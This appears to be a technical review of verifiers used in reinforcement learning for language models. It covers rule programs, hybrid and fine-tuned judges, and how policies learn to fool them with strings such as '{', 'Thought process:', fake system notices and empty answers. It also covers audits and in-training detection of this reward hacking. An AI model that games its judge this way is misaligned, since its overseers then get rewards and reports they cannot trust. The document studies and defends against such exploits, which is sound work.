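Huang and colleagues tested three widely used programs on a 32B reasoning model's answers, using GPT-4o's labels as ground truth. At least about 99% of the mathematics answers each program accepted were correct. The table shows each program's recall, or true-positive rate. The first four datasets contain mathematics problems, and WebInstruct-Verified covers subjects such as physics and finance.

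| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average of the four | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

The 86% average that Huang and colleagues highlight is for Verl, which mostly compares text. The other two programs can interpret mathematical notation and miss about half as many correct answers. They still make mistakes that a person would not, such as rejecting 45° when the reference was π/4.

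Recall also falls as policies get stronger. Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from two models that reason at length, and clearly more from weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models solve the harder questions, whose answers are more complex and more difficult to match. A program that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

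The program's settings also affect its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of reference answers rewritten in mathematically equivalent forms. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, so developers can't assume high precision either.

In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. These wrong rejections slow learning and can lower the final accuracy. Policies partly adapt by learning the format that the checker expects, but this isn't always desirable. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English and the policy switched to Chinese.

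### Consulting a model only on rejected answers

A hybrid verifier runs the rule program first. If the program accepts the answer, the policy gets the reward. If not, a language model compares the answer with the reference and makes the final decision. The model can then recover some of the correct answers that the rules missed:

hybrid recall = rule recall + (1 − rule recall) × model's recall on rejected answers

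On DeepScaleR, Math-Verify had a recall of 0.935, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B accepted half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected. Their combined recall is therefore 0.935 + 0.065 × 0.50 = 0.968, which matches the figure Huang and colleagues measured. Alone, the model had a recall of only 0.774, because it reasoned too much about easy comparisons. Applying the rules first therefore also keeps a small model from rejecting plainly correct answers.

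Rule checks that run before a model judge don't protect it against exploits. An answer consisting only of "{" doesn't match the reference, so the rule check rejects it and passes it to the model, as it does with almost every wrong answer.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and gets half of them right. Rules with a recall of 0.93 and no false positives accept 465 answers and send the other 535, of which only 35 are correct, to a model. If the model has a recall of 0.6 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2%, it accepts 21 more correct answers and 10 wrong ones. If the policy learns tricks that raise the model's FPR to 50%, the model accepts 250 wrong answers, and about a third of all rewards go to wrong answers. The model's recall therefore limits how much the hybrid can gain over rules alone, while the potential loss depends on the model's FPR during training.

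### A more accurate verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues compared these arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. In each step, the policy wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 questions. Math-Verify graded them, either alone or followed by one of several 1.5B models. These included R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was not trained as a verifier; R1-Distill-Verifier, a version of it that they fine-tuned for the task; and General-Verifier, which comes from another group.

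Precision and recall in the table are for the answers that the rules had rejected, averaged over the four mathematics collections. The last three columns give the trained policies' scores in per cent. The scores for the first two collections are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the score for WebInstruct-Verified is from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model behind the rules | Precision | Recall | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
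|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Before training, the policy scored 41.0 on the mathematics benchmarks and 36.4 on GPQA-Diamond. Most of the improvement on mathematics therefore came from training with the rules alone. Adding the untrained 1.5B model raised the score by another 2.3 points.

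R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it came from, but it added only 0.6 points on DeepScaleR and did worse than the rules alone on the other two collections. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy finished slightly below its starting score. These figures overstate the verifier's benefit because they come from the best checkpoint of each run and exclude the later collapse.

General-Verifier was the most accurate of the three models and did well on every collection, so accuracy is not harmful in itself. But Huang and colleagues report only one run for each combination, and some of the differences are small. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the lead of 45.0 over 41.4 amounts to seven questions.

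To test whether a policy was exploiting its verifier, the researchers drew 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, had the policy answer them, and graded the answers with GPT-4o instead of the small model. In a healthy run, the training reward and the GPT-4o reward stay close together. With R1-Distill-Verifier on DeepScaleR, they stayed close for about 450 steps. Then the training reward jumped, and towards the end of the run the GPT-4o reward fell steeply. The two separated after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct-Verified, so a 150-step trial run would have looked healthy on all three datasets. The gap on WebInstruct-Verified reached roughly 0.2.

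Gupta and Joshi describe a similar hybrid, TinyV, whose 1.5B model added 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. They note that nobody has reported TinyV's false-positive rate.

### How fine-tuning can add weaknesses

Huang and colleagues made R1-Distill-Verifier by fine-tuning a 1.5B model on its own judgments. They wanted it to overthink less and write shorter judgments. A 32B model first answered 1,000 DeepScaleR questions eight times each, and GPT-4o labelled the answers. The 1.5B model then judged the answers, and the researchers kept the roughly 20,000 judgments that agreed with GPT-4o as training data.

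Every answer in this data came from a capable model attempting the problem. The verifier could learn that 45° equals π/4, but it had few chances to learn that "{" is not an answer. Training a verifier to match answers that look different may also lead it to accept answers that don't match.

The fine-tuned verifier was easier to fool on average. It accepted 18.8% of the strings across the 13 families of deceptive text, compared with 12.3% for the original model. Acceptance of fake system notices rose from 1.7% to 32.5%, while acceptance of random characters fell from 20.8% to 10.6%. The direction of these changes would have been a poor predictor of which exploits the policy discovered in training, because random characters were one of the two it found.

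The comparison is also flawed because Huang and colleagues showed the question to the fine-tuned verifier but not to the original model. In the master-key test, showing the question made judges accept far more empty answers, so the prompt may have caused part of the difference. Lyu and colleagues kept each verifier's usual prompt, so their comparison of the two verifiers has the same flaw. They attribute the different training outcomes to how often each verifier accepted the exploits the policy wrote.

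### A verdict-only verifier in training

xVerify-3B, the verifier that writes only a verdict, stayed in line with GPT-4o's grades when Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it behind the rules. On the answers that the rules had rejected, it had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.78, so it recovered fewer correct answers than General-Verifier did.

The policy's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550. The best checkpoint trained with rules alone reached 15.3%, and the best one trained with the original 1.5B model reached 20.4%. The 1.3-point lead over the latter means little, since accuracy in the xVerify run fluctuated by several points between checkpoints. The result does show that a robust verifier need not lower the policy's accuracy.

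This was one run, and the last reported checkpoint came only about 100 steps after R1-Distill-Verifier had failed. In a harder test, Lyu and colleagues taught six policies to write known exploits and then trained them against xVerify-0.5B, and none of the six went on to exploit it.

General-Verifier, which writes out its reasoning, has a more mixed record. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used it as the only reward for a 0.5B policy, and all five runs collapsed. The policy submitted unfinished solutions with no answer, and the verifier made up an answer while grading and approved it. General-Verifier had worked well for Huang and colleagues, who used a larger policy and ran a rule program before the verifier. The rule program alone can't explain the difference, because it would have passed these unfinished solutions to the verifier. A program that rejected every solution without a final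 answer would have stopped the exploit.

### Adding first sentences to the training data

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the weakness with a five-step procedure that adds empty answers to a verifier's training data. They call the resulting models Master Reward Models, or Master-RMs.

1. Start with 160,000 graded examples, which an earlier project had released. Each contains a question, a reference answer, an answer by Qwen2.5-7B and a YES or NO from Qwen2.5-72B.
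2. Draw 20,000 of the questions at random and have GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each.
3. Keep only the first sentence of each solution. This is usually an announcement, for instance that the solver must find the median and the average.
4. Label all 20,000 sentences NO, and check that none of the ten master keys used for testing is among them.
5. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples for one pass, so that they output only YES or NO.

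The recipe takes little work because nobody has to grade the new examples. Each is a first sentence that contains no result, so it can be labeled wrong whatever the question was. Qwen2.5-72B, which graded the original examples, is very easy to fool with master keys, but this did little harm because the answers it graded were ordinary.

Multi-sub RM, one of the specialised verifiers in the master-key test, started from the same 7B model and was trained on only the 160,000 examples, so comparing against it can isolate the effect of the new examples. The table gives false-positive rates on the ten master keys. It also gives agreement with human graders (kappa) and accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard, as a check on ordinary grading.

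| Judge | Training examples | Average FPR (%) | Worst FPR (%) | Kappa with humans | VerifyBench-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 80.2 |
| Multi-sub RM | 160,000 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 82.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 180,000 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 84.4 |
| Master-RM-32B | 180,000 | 0.8 | 5.4 | 0.87 | 86.8 |

Most of the improvement in the average came from the ordinary graded examples, perhaps helped by a prompt that told the verifier to treat unclear solutions as wrong. The first sentences mainly removed the remaining weaknesses. Multi-sub RM still accepted a blank space on 11.5% of the NaturalReasoning questions, compared with 0.1% for Master-RM-7B. The extra NO labels did not noticeably worsen ordinary grading, since the 0.01 difference in kappa is well within the margin of error.

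The 32B Master-RM was slightly easier to fool than the 7B one. Nearly all of the 32B model's mistakes were on NaturalReasoning, where it accepted 3.6% of the master keys. A 7B verifier trained this way is good enough that using a 32B one adds little robustness.

### Patterns that the training did not cover

Eight of the ten master keys are a blank space, a punctuation mark or a single word. These look nothing like the sentences that Zhao and colleagues added, so Master-RM's resistance extends beyond that kind of text. But ten very short strings are a small sample of what a policy might write. Li and colleagues tested the published Master-RM-7B on several hundred new strings. On a held-out test set, its false-positive rate was 1.0%, compared with 1.5% for Multi-sub RM.

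They also used a stricter measure, which counts a question as failed if the verifier accepts at least one string from a large pool. The table gives the percentage of failed questions.

| Verifier | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 2.3 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Master-RM-7B | 2.3 | 9.6 | 8.9 | 2.3 |

The two verifiers are almost equally robust here, so the 20,000 first sentences gave little protection against unfamiliar strings. Their robustness comes from the base model, the prompt or the ordinary graded examples. When Li and colleagues added the strings to the end of a wrong solution instead of submitting them alone, neither verifier accepted any of the resulting answers.

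These strings had worked on other judges, and strings chosen for Master-RM might work better on it. General-Verifier failed on at most 3.8% of the questions in the same test, but it failed on 32% of the MATH questions when Li and colleagues used a type of string suited to it.

The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number. Li and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the Llama-based Omni-Judge to reject different selections of strings, then measured their false-positive rates on strings outside the training set.

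| Strings used in training | FPR on other strings (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4 |
| The ten master keys | 15.0 |
| Ten strings that cover nine types | 4.0 |
| The ten strings that fooled the judge most often | 98.2 |
| Fifty strings, mostly of two types | 99.9 |

The last two selections made the judge much worse, although it still rejected nearly all the strings it was trained on. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so another run may give different values. The same experiment on Multi-sub RM gave rates of 1% or less for every number of strings tested. A narrow selection is therefore not always harmful, but a developer can only find out by testing the judge on types of text left out of its training.

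Li and colleagues also showed that this kind of fine-tuning can work during policy training. They trained a 0.5B policy on MATH problems with Qwen3-30B as the judge, using the original judge in ten runs and a version fine-tuned on deceptive strings and realistic wrong answers in another ten. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers out of 8,000. Five runs with the original judge collapsed, and none with the fine-tuned judge did. On GSM8K, the counts were three and none.

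Most of the exploits against the original judge were completely empty answers. Over 20 runs with each version of the judge, the number of these answers fell from 11,594 to 74. The researchers had chosen the training strings without knowing that policies would find this exploit, so the protection extended to at least one pattern that the policy found on its own. However, the judge was larger than most small judges, and the policy was very weak.

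Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a policy against a Master-RM. Zhao and colleagues call their verifiers safe to use in training, but their evidence comes only from fixed answers. Gupta and Joshi list this as a gap.

Policies on other tasks may also find exploits that no one would predict from a list of empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes one from a training run in which a language model judged part of the agent's work. On search tasks, the agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complicated code, which the judge accepted. The developers stopped this by adding a general style check to the verifier, but they could only do so after noticing the problem.

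### Which arrangement suits which answer

The choice depends mainly on how many correct forms an answer can take.

| Kind of answer | Suggested arrangement |
|---|---|
| Whole number or option letter | Rule program alone |
| Formula, angle, set or quantity with a unit | Rule program, then a verdict-only verifier |
| Short answer in words | The same, with the question in the verifier's prompt if needed |
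| Proof, essay or program | Comparison with a single reference is not enough |

A model verifier adds little to a rule check when the answers are whole numbers. Lyu and colleagues used only problems with such answers and checked their rule program's verdicts by hand on 200 responses. The program was right on 195. In the other five, the policy had written the correct number but had not put it in the required box. A developer who can choose the training questions can avoid most of the problem by choosing ones with whole-number answers.

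For formulas and units, the rules in Huang and colleagues' tests missed between 5% and 22% of correct answers, depending on the program and the dataset. A better program or different settings are worth trying before adding a model, since switching from Verl to Math-Verify recovers about half of the missed answers with almost no overhead. A verifier can then handle the rest, and Huang and colleagues recommend one that outputs only a verdict. xVerify-0.5B has done well in every test so far, but its licence allows only non-commercial use.

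The case for a model verifier is strongest for short answers in words, where rule checks missed 42% to 65% of correct answers. The verifier decides a large share of these cases, so its false positives also matter most here. If no ready-made verifier fits the subject, the best-supported option is to fine-tune a 7B model on graded answers from that subject. The training data should include empty answers, opening sentences on their own and several other kinds of text that contain no solution, all labelled wrong.

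In any hybrid, the format check recommended earlier for judges belongs between the rules and the model, where it stops most empty answers from reaching the model.

None of these arrangements can correct a faulty reference answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming benchmark, are wrong. A policy trained on such references loses rewards for correct answers however good the verifier is. Developers should therefore check a sample of the references by hand before blaming the verifier for rejecting correct answers.

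## Testing the judge and the policy before training

A developer can test which known exploits a judge accepts, but the results don't show which exploit a policy will learn. A string that the judge always accepts does no harm if the policy never produces it. Lyu and colleagues therefore test the policy as well as the judge.

### Measuring exposure

A pattern's propensity is how often the policy produces it before training. Its exposure is the propensity multiplied by the judge's FPR on that pattern, which gives the number of rewards the pattern can expect to earn at the start:

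rewards per step = answers per step × propensity × FPR

The audit has four steps.

1. Choose the patterns and fix one exact string for each. Lyu and colleagues used 14: one string from each of the 13 families of deceptive text, and "Thought process:".
2. Submit each string to the judge as the answer to several hundred questions (they used 471), with the prompt and settings planned for training. The share accepted is the FPR.
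3. Sample the starting policy on the training questions and count how many answers consist mainly of each pattern. They took 16 answers to each of 250 questions. These 4,000 answers are about 5% of what one of their training runs generates.
4. Multiply the two rates, rank the patterns, and record the ranking before training starts.

The example below assumes 256 answers per step, as in their runs.

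| Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 63% | 256 × 0.04 × 0.63 = 6.5 |
| B | 0.3% | 90% | 256 × 0.003 × 0.90 = 0.7 |

Ranking by FPR alone would put pattern B first, although pattern A produces about nine times as many rewards. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step. Pattern A is well above that level and pattern B is well below it.

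The level of 1.92 applies to runs of 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation begins at roughly step 281/r, where r is the rewards per step at the start of training. Their fitted formula gives about step 41 for pattern A and step 410 for pattern B, so a longer run might reach pattern B too, but they did not train long enough to check.

The sample of policy answers has to be large. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 answers, its propensity is probably below 0.075%, which means fewer than 0.2 rewards per step. With only 400 answers, the limit is ten times higher, about 1.9 rewards per step, which would barely rule out a dangerous pattern.

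### The seeding experiment

The policy in these experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote any of the 14 patterns on its own. Even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. Lyu and colleagues therefore taught the policy to write them by fine-tuning it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploit strings. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated these percentages, so that each pattern appeared at each percentage in one version. This changed how often the policy wrote a pattern (its propensity) without changing the judge's FPR on that pattern.

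The 36 main runs used seven judges. Four graded both hard and easy questions (24 runs), and three graded only hard ones (9 runs). The other three runs were controls whose fine-tuning data contained no exploits. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited when the share of outputs that were wrong, contained the pattern and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

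Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs. The table compares measures a developer could have used to predict this. The AUC is the chance that a pattern the policy exploited scored higher on the measure than one it did not exploit. It was calculated on the 24 runs with the first four judges.

| Measure before training | Top-ranked pattern was the first exploited | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
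| FPR alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

FPR alone separates dangerous patterns from harmless ones fairly well, but exposure is much better at predicting which pattern a policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the pattern the policy exploited first had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity. The judge's accuracy was not a useful guide, since policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

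Lyu and colleagues derived the 1.92 level from the first four judges, and it then correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the other three judges. The evidence is weaker than the number of runs suggests, though, because the 12 runs with exploitation started from only three versions of the policy.

### Smaller doses

Exploit strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, far more than a developer would include by accident. In each of six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs in which exposure disagreed with either FPR or propensity. The table covers two runs for each pair.

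| Judge | Pattern | Propensity (%) | FPR (%) | Rewards per step | First exploited at step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim backed by supposed authority | 2.1–2.2 | 61 | 3.3–3.4 | 60 and 50 |
| | claim with a sham explanation | 0.4–0.6 | 90 | 0.9–1.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.5–2.6 | 69 | 4.3–4.6 | 40 and 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.6–0.7 | 86 | 1.2–1.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim with a sham explanation | 1.4–1.6 | 90 | 3.2–3.7 | 60 and 50 |
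| | fake system notice | 1.9–2.0 | 30 | 1.4–1.6 | – |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure, and did so within the range of steps predicted beforehand. Predictions based on FPR alone would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and predictions based on propensity alone would have been wrong for the third.

Lyu and colleagues chose these cases to be clear. They trained a policy only if its top pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next one, and they dropped another pair because its ranking was too uncertain. When two patterns have similar exposures, a developer should treat both as likely to come first.

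### The fine-tuned verifier and its base model

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model into a more accurate verifier, R1-Distill-Verifier. A policy learned to fool this verifier but not the original model, and exposure helps explain why.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both judges, so any difference in outcome had to come from the judges. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard questions, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs but the base model in only one. That was also the only run with the base model as judge in which a pattern exceeded 1.92 rewards per step.

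The base model was therefore vulnerable, but exploiting it required a policy that wrote the right pattern more often. This doesn't fully explain the original result, because nobody measured how often Huang and colleagues' policy wrote "{" before training. That policy wasn't seeded, but it wrote 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as in the later experiment, so even a very rare string had many chances to appear.

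### Blocking one pattern at a time

Lyu and colleagues simulated using a rule to reject a dangerous pattern by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked in each. In two of them, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy switched to a different pattern, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. In the remaining two, they blocked the pattern with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run.

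Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while FPR did not predict it in any. In the fourth run, exposure wrongly predicted a fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the notice earned little more reward than an average answer.

A pattern with low exposure can also take over later. In three of the first four small-dose runs, the pattern with the higher FPR replaced the first one by step 300, although it started at only 0.9 to 1.5 rewards per step. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group, the group's mean reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then gain an advantage.

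A developer who blocks a pattern should therefore recalculate the ranking and not ignore rare patterns with a high FPR. The format check recommended earlier is safer than a list of banned strings because none of the 14 strings contained a boxed final answer.

### Why exploitation began only on hard questions

Lyu and colleagues sorted the questions by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts, classing those it solved once or twice as hard and those it solved five to seven times as easy. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of questions. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy questions did not spread even though they started at up to 9.4 rewards per step.

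The judges weren't easier to fool on hard questions, since they accepted 14.7% of the exploit strings on both sets. The difference comes from the way GRPO compares answers within a group. If the judge accepts a share *q* of a group of eight, each accepted answer gets

advantage = √(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q))

This is the earlier advantage formula with a reward of 1 and a mean of *q*. The factor of 7/8 appears because the training software divides by seven instead of eight when it estimates the standard deviation.

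Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 20% of answers on hard questions and 64% on easy ones:

- Hard, *q* = 0.20: √(7 × 0.80 ÷ (8 × 0.20)) = √3.5 ≈ 1.9
- Easy, *q* = 0.64: √(7 × 0.36 ÷ (8 × 0.64)) = √0.49 ≈ 0.7

Each successful exploit therefore gets more than two and a half times as much reinforcement on hard questions as on easy ones. Rejections make the pattern less likely, so on average it gains only if the judge accepts it more often than other answers in the group. Pattern A from the example has an FPR of 63%, which is far above the 20% on hard questions but just below the 64% on easy ones. It would spread on the hard questions but not on the easy ones, even though it earns the same 6.5 rewards per step on both.

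A refined score takes this into account:

propensity × (FPR − q) ÷ √(q(1 − q))

It raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by ranking the harmless patterns on easy questions lower. It needs only one extra measurement, the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts.

The hard and easy questions came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer separate support for the mechanism in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They studied how to allocate a limited number of stricter checks during GRPO, and their analysis favours checking groups in which the ordinary check accepts the fewest answers. They used the starting policy to estimate how much advantage exploits would keep after the stricter checks. In 33 of 39 runs, the sign of this estimate correctly predicted whether the checks would suppress hacking.

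Models can learn to exploit some kinds of reward even when the questions are easy. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a model with 1 billion parameters that earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" in short texts. The bonus was half saturated after 38 steps when the visible task was nearly impossible, after 47 when it was trivial, and after 77 when the model could gradually improve at it. Because the bonus was added to the task score, answers with full marks on the task could still receive different rewards. A yes/no judge that accepts every answer in a group gives them all the same reward, so the model has no such difference to exploit.

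### How far the threshold carries over

Lyu and colleagues trained one 1.5B policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The policy learned already known exploit patterns from artificial examples. It used no exploits in the three control runs or in a separate unseeded run against R1-Distill-Verifier. The experiments show which known exploit spreads once a policy has started using it, but not how often policies start on their own.

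The level of 1.92 should not serve as a safety limit for other training runs. Prime Intellect also rewarded single words in stories about an ancient forest. Before training, "Tuesday" appeared in only 0.16% of the stories, which is about 0.2 rewards per step, yet after 100 steps it appeared in nearly half of them. "Copper" started at 0.31% and reached half of the stories after 45 steps. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was a hundred times higher than in Lyu and colleagues' runs, which probably explains much of the difference. Developers with other settings can still rank patterns by exposure, but they would need trial runs to find the dangerous level.

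Very low propensities are also hard to measure. In *reward hacking indicators*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI tried to estimate them for programming exploits. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early in training, the method underestimated the true rate by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Most early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so the prepared openings missed them. A rising estimate did predict which exploits would become common, but mainly when the researchers compared a model trained on exploits with models that were not.

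Exposure also doesn't show how much damage an exploit will do. Egashira and colleagues tested this with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase. Before training, they used gold labels to measure whether answers with the phrase were better or worse than other answers to the same question. Common phrases that went with worse answers led to collapse, and those that went with better answers usually led to a plateau, because the policy kept solving problems while it used the phrase. By this measure, an exploit that replaces the solution altogether, such as "{", is among the most dangerous.

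### Testing for errors that are not on the list

The most important pattern missing from the 14 is a fluent solution that contains a mistake. Lyu and colleagues' detectors treat any answer with real mathematical work as an ordinary attempt, so these mistakes never enter the ranking. But policies learned to exploit them in Zhou's experiments with reference-free judges.

Zhou proposes a score that covers all wrong answers at once:

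risk score = FPR on the policy's own wrong answers × (1 − accuracy)

This has the same form as exposure, with "any wrong answer" as the pattern. For the 4B model that judged its own mathematics answers, the score was 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51, so about half of its answers were both wrong and accepted before training began. With 256 answers per step, that would be about 130 undeserved rewards per step, far more than any of the seeded strings earned. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers, its FPR was only 0.13, and reward hacking was weaker.

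The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, because every reward for a string such as "{" reinforces the same output, whereas wrong solutions differ from one another and may share little that the policy can repeat. Zhou uses the score only to rank settings by risk. The score also requires gold labels. An empty string is wrong whatever the question, but Moya and colleagues proved that it is impossible to tell from the judge's verdicts alone which of the full solutions it accepts are wrong.

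Zhou's test on programming problems adds selection pressure without training by picking one program at random from those the judge accepts. The judge–truth gap grew from 0.20 with one program per problem to 0.59 with 16, while the share of selected programs that were correct barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.29. A judge with purely random errors would also show a growing gap, because 16 attempts give it more chances to accept an incorrect program. The test therefore measures how much room there is for exploitation, but it doesn't show whether a policy can learn to exploit the judge.

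Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, checked such a forecast against actual training. The rewards came from about three tests per programming task. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the policy and counted those that passed these tests but failed a stricter set of about a hundred. The tasks with the most such programs were largely the ones on which the policy later earned false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

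The false rewards did not increase over 400 steps of GRPO, and the policy finished only 0.2 percentage points behind one trained on the stricter tests. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were all different, so the policy had apparently not found a common trick. Only about half of the false rewards went to programs that were verifiably wrong, so the stricter tests were an imperfect standard too.

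Software can also search for new patterns. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) automatically generates altered answers and looks for those that a checker accepts but a stricter version rejects. Math-Verify, the rule program that Huang and colleagues used, accepted all ten answers that mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer. Ray's method tests only the checker, so a developer still has to measure how often the policy writes such answers.

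The practical equivalent for a judge is to collect the policy's answers to questions with gold labels and read the wrong answers that the judge accepts. If many share a feature, such as a skipped step or a confident closing check, the developer can add that feature to the list of patterns and measure its propensity and FPR.

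## Detecting exploitation during training

Reward can rise because the policy is solving more problems or because it is fooling the judge more often, and telling which requires information other than the reward. The checks below start with the most reliable and end with the one that takes the most work.

### A hidden gold sample

Before training, the developer sets aside a few hundred questions with known answers. The current policy answers them at regular intervals during training, and both the judge and a gold checker grade the results. If the share of answers the judge accepts keeps rising while accuracy under the gold checker stalls or falls, the policy is exploiting the judge.

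Lyu and colleagues ran such a check every 10 steps, with two answers to each of 100 questions. Their alarm went off at the 5-point rise described earlier, measured from step 0 so that the judge's original errors could not trigger it. By then, the judge had already rewarded the exploit between 234 and 804 times. The alarm covered only known patterns. To catch fluent mistakes as well, a developer should count every wrong answer the judge accepts.

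The check can miss damage confined to a few questions. For instance, overall accuracy did not reveal that the policy had stopped naming the capitals of former states. Hacking can also rise within a few steps of a good result. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tested this with a score meant to measure how far a model has internalised its flawed reward. It found that versions of a model that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score reached 37% within 20 steps, compared with 25% for versions that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score.

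### The false-positive rate and how many answers it takes

The wrong answers in the same sample give the judge's FPR. Suppose the FPR was 5% before training and the developer wants to know if it has reached 15%. Out of 100 wrong answers, the judge should accept about 5 at the first rate and about 15 at the second. Both counts vary by chance, so the developer has to set the alarm threshold between them. The binomial distribution gives the chance of an alarm at each rate.

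| Wrong answers in the sample | Alarm if the judge accepts at least | Chance of an alarm at an FPR of 5% | Chance of an alarm at an FPR of 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 35% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 78% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 94% |

About 100 wrong answers are therefore enough, and 20 are far too few. If the starting FPR is also estimated from a sample of the same size, each sample needs about 140 wrong answers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

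With a false-alarm rate of 2.8% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 checks is 58%. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that to about 2%, and a judge with an FPR of 15% still sets off both alarms 89% of the time. These figures assume independent answers at each check, so reusing the same questions makes them somewhat optimistic.

The number of answers to grade depends on the policy's accuracy. Collecting 100 wrong answers takes about 250 answers if the policy is right 60% of the time, and 1,000 if it is right 90% of the time. The FPR can rise without exploitation, because as the policy learns the easy questions, its remaining mistakes are on harder ones, which may be harder to judge. Comparing the FPR on the same questions over time helps to rule this out.

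### Answer length and distance from the starting model

Measuring answer length requires no labels, so a developer can track it at every step. An exploit can make answers shorter or longer. The collapse to short openers such as "Thought process:" is the extreme case of shortening. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a run took 2.7 hours when an exploit took over and shortened the answers, and 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, so a training run that suddenly speeds up is also worth checking. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on science questions and saw answers lengthen instead. Late in training, every answer ran to the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

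Answers also grew longer in the successful Countdown run, so a change in length is a reason to run the gold check early, not proof of hacking. Tracking length will not detect an exploit that leaves it unchanged.

The usual measure of distance from the starting model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

distance = average over the policy's answers of log(probability under the policy ÷ probability under the starting model)

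Measuring how far the policy has moved from its starting point catches a sudden change of style even if the length stays the same. But the policy also moves as it learns to solve problems, and there is no established distance at which hacking begins.

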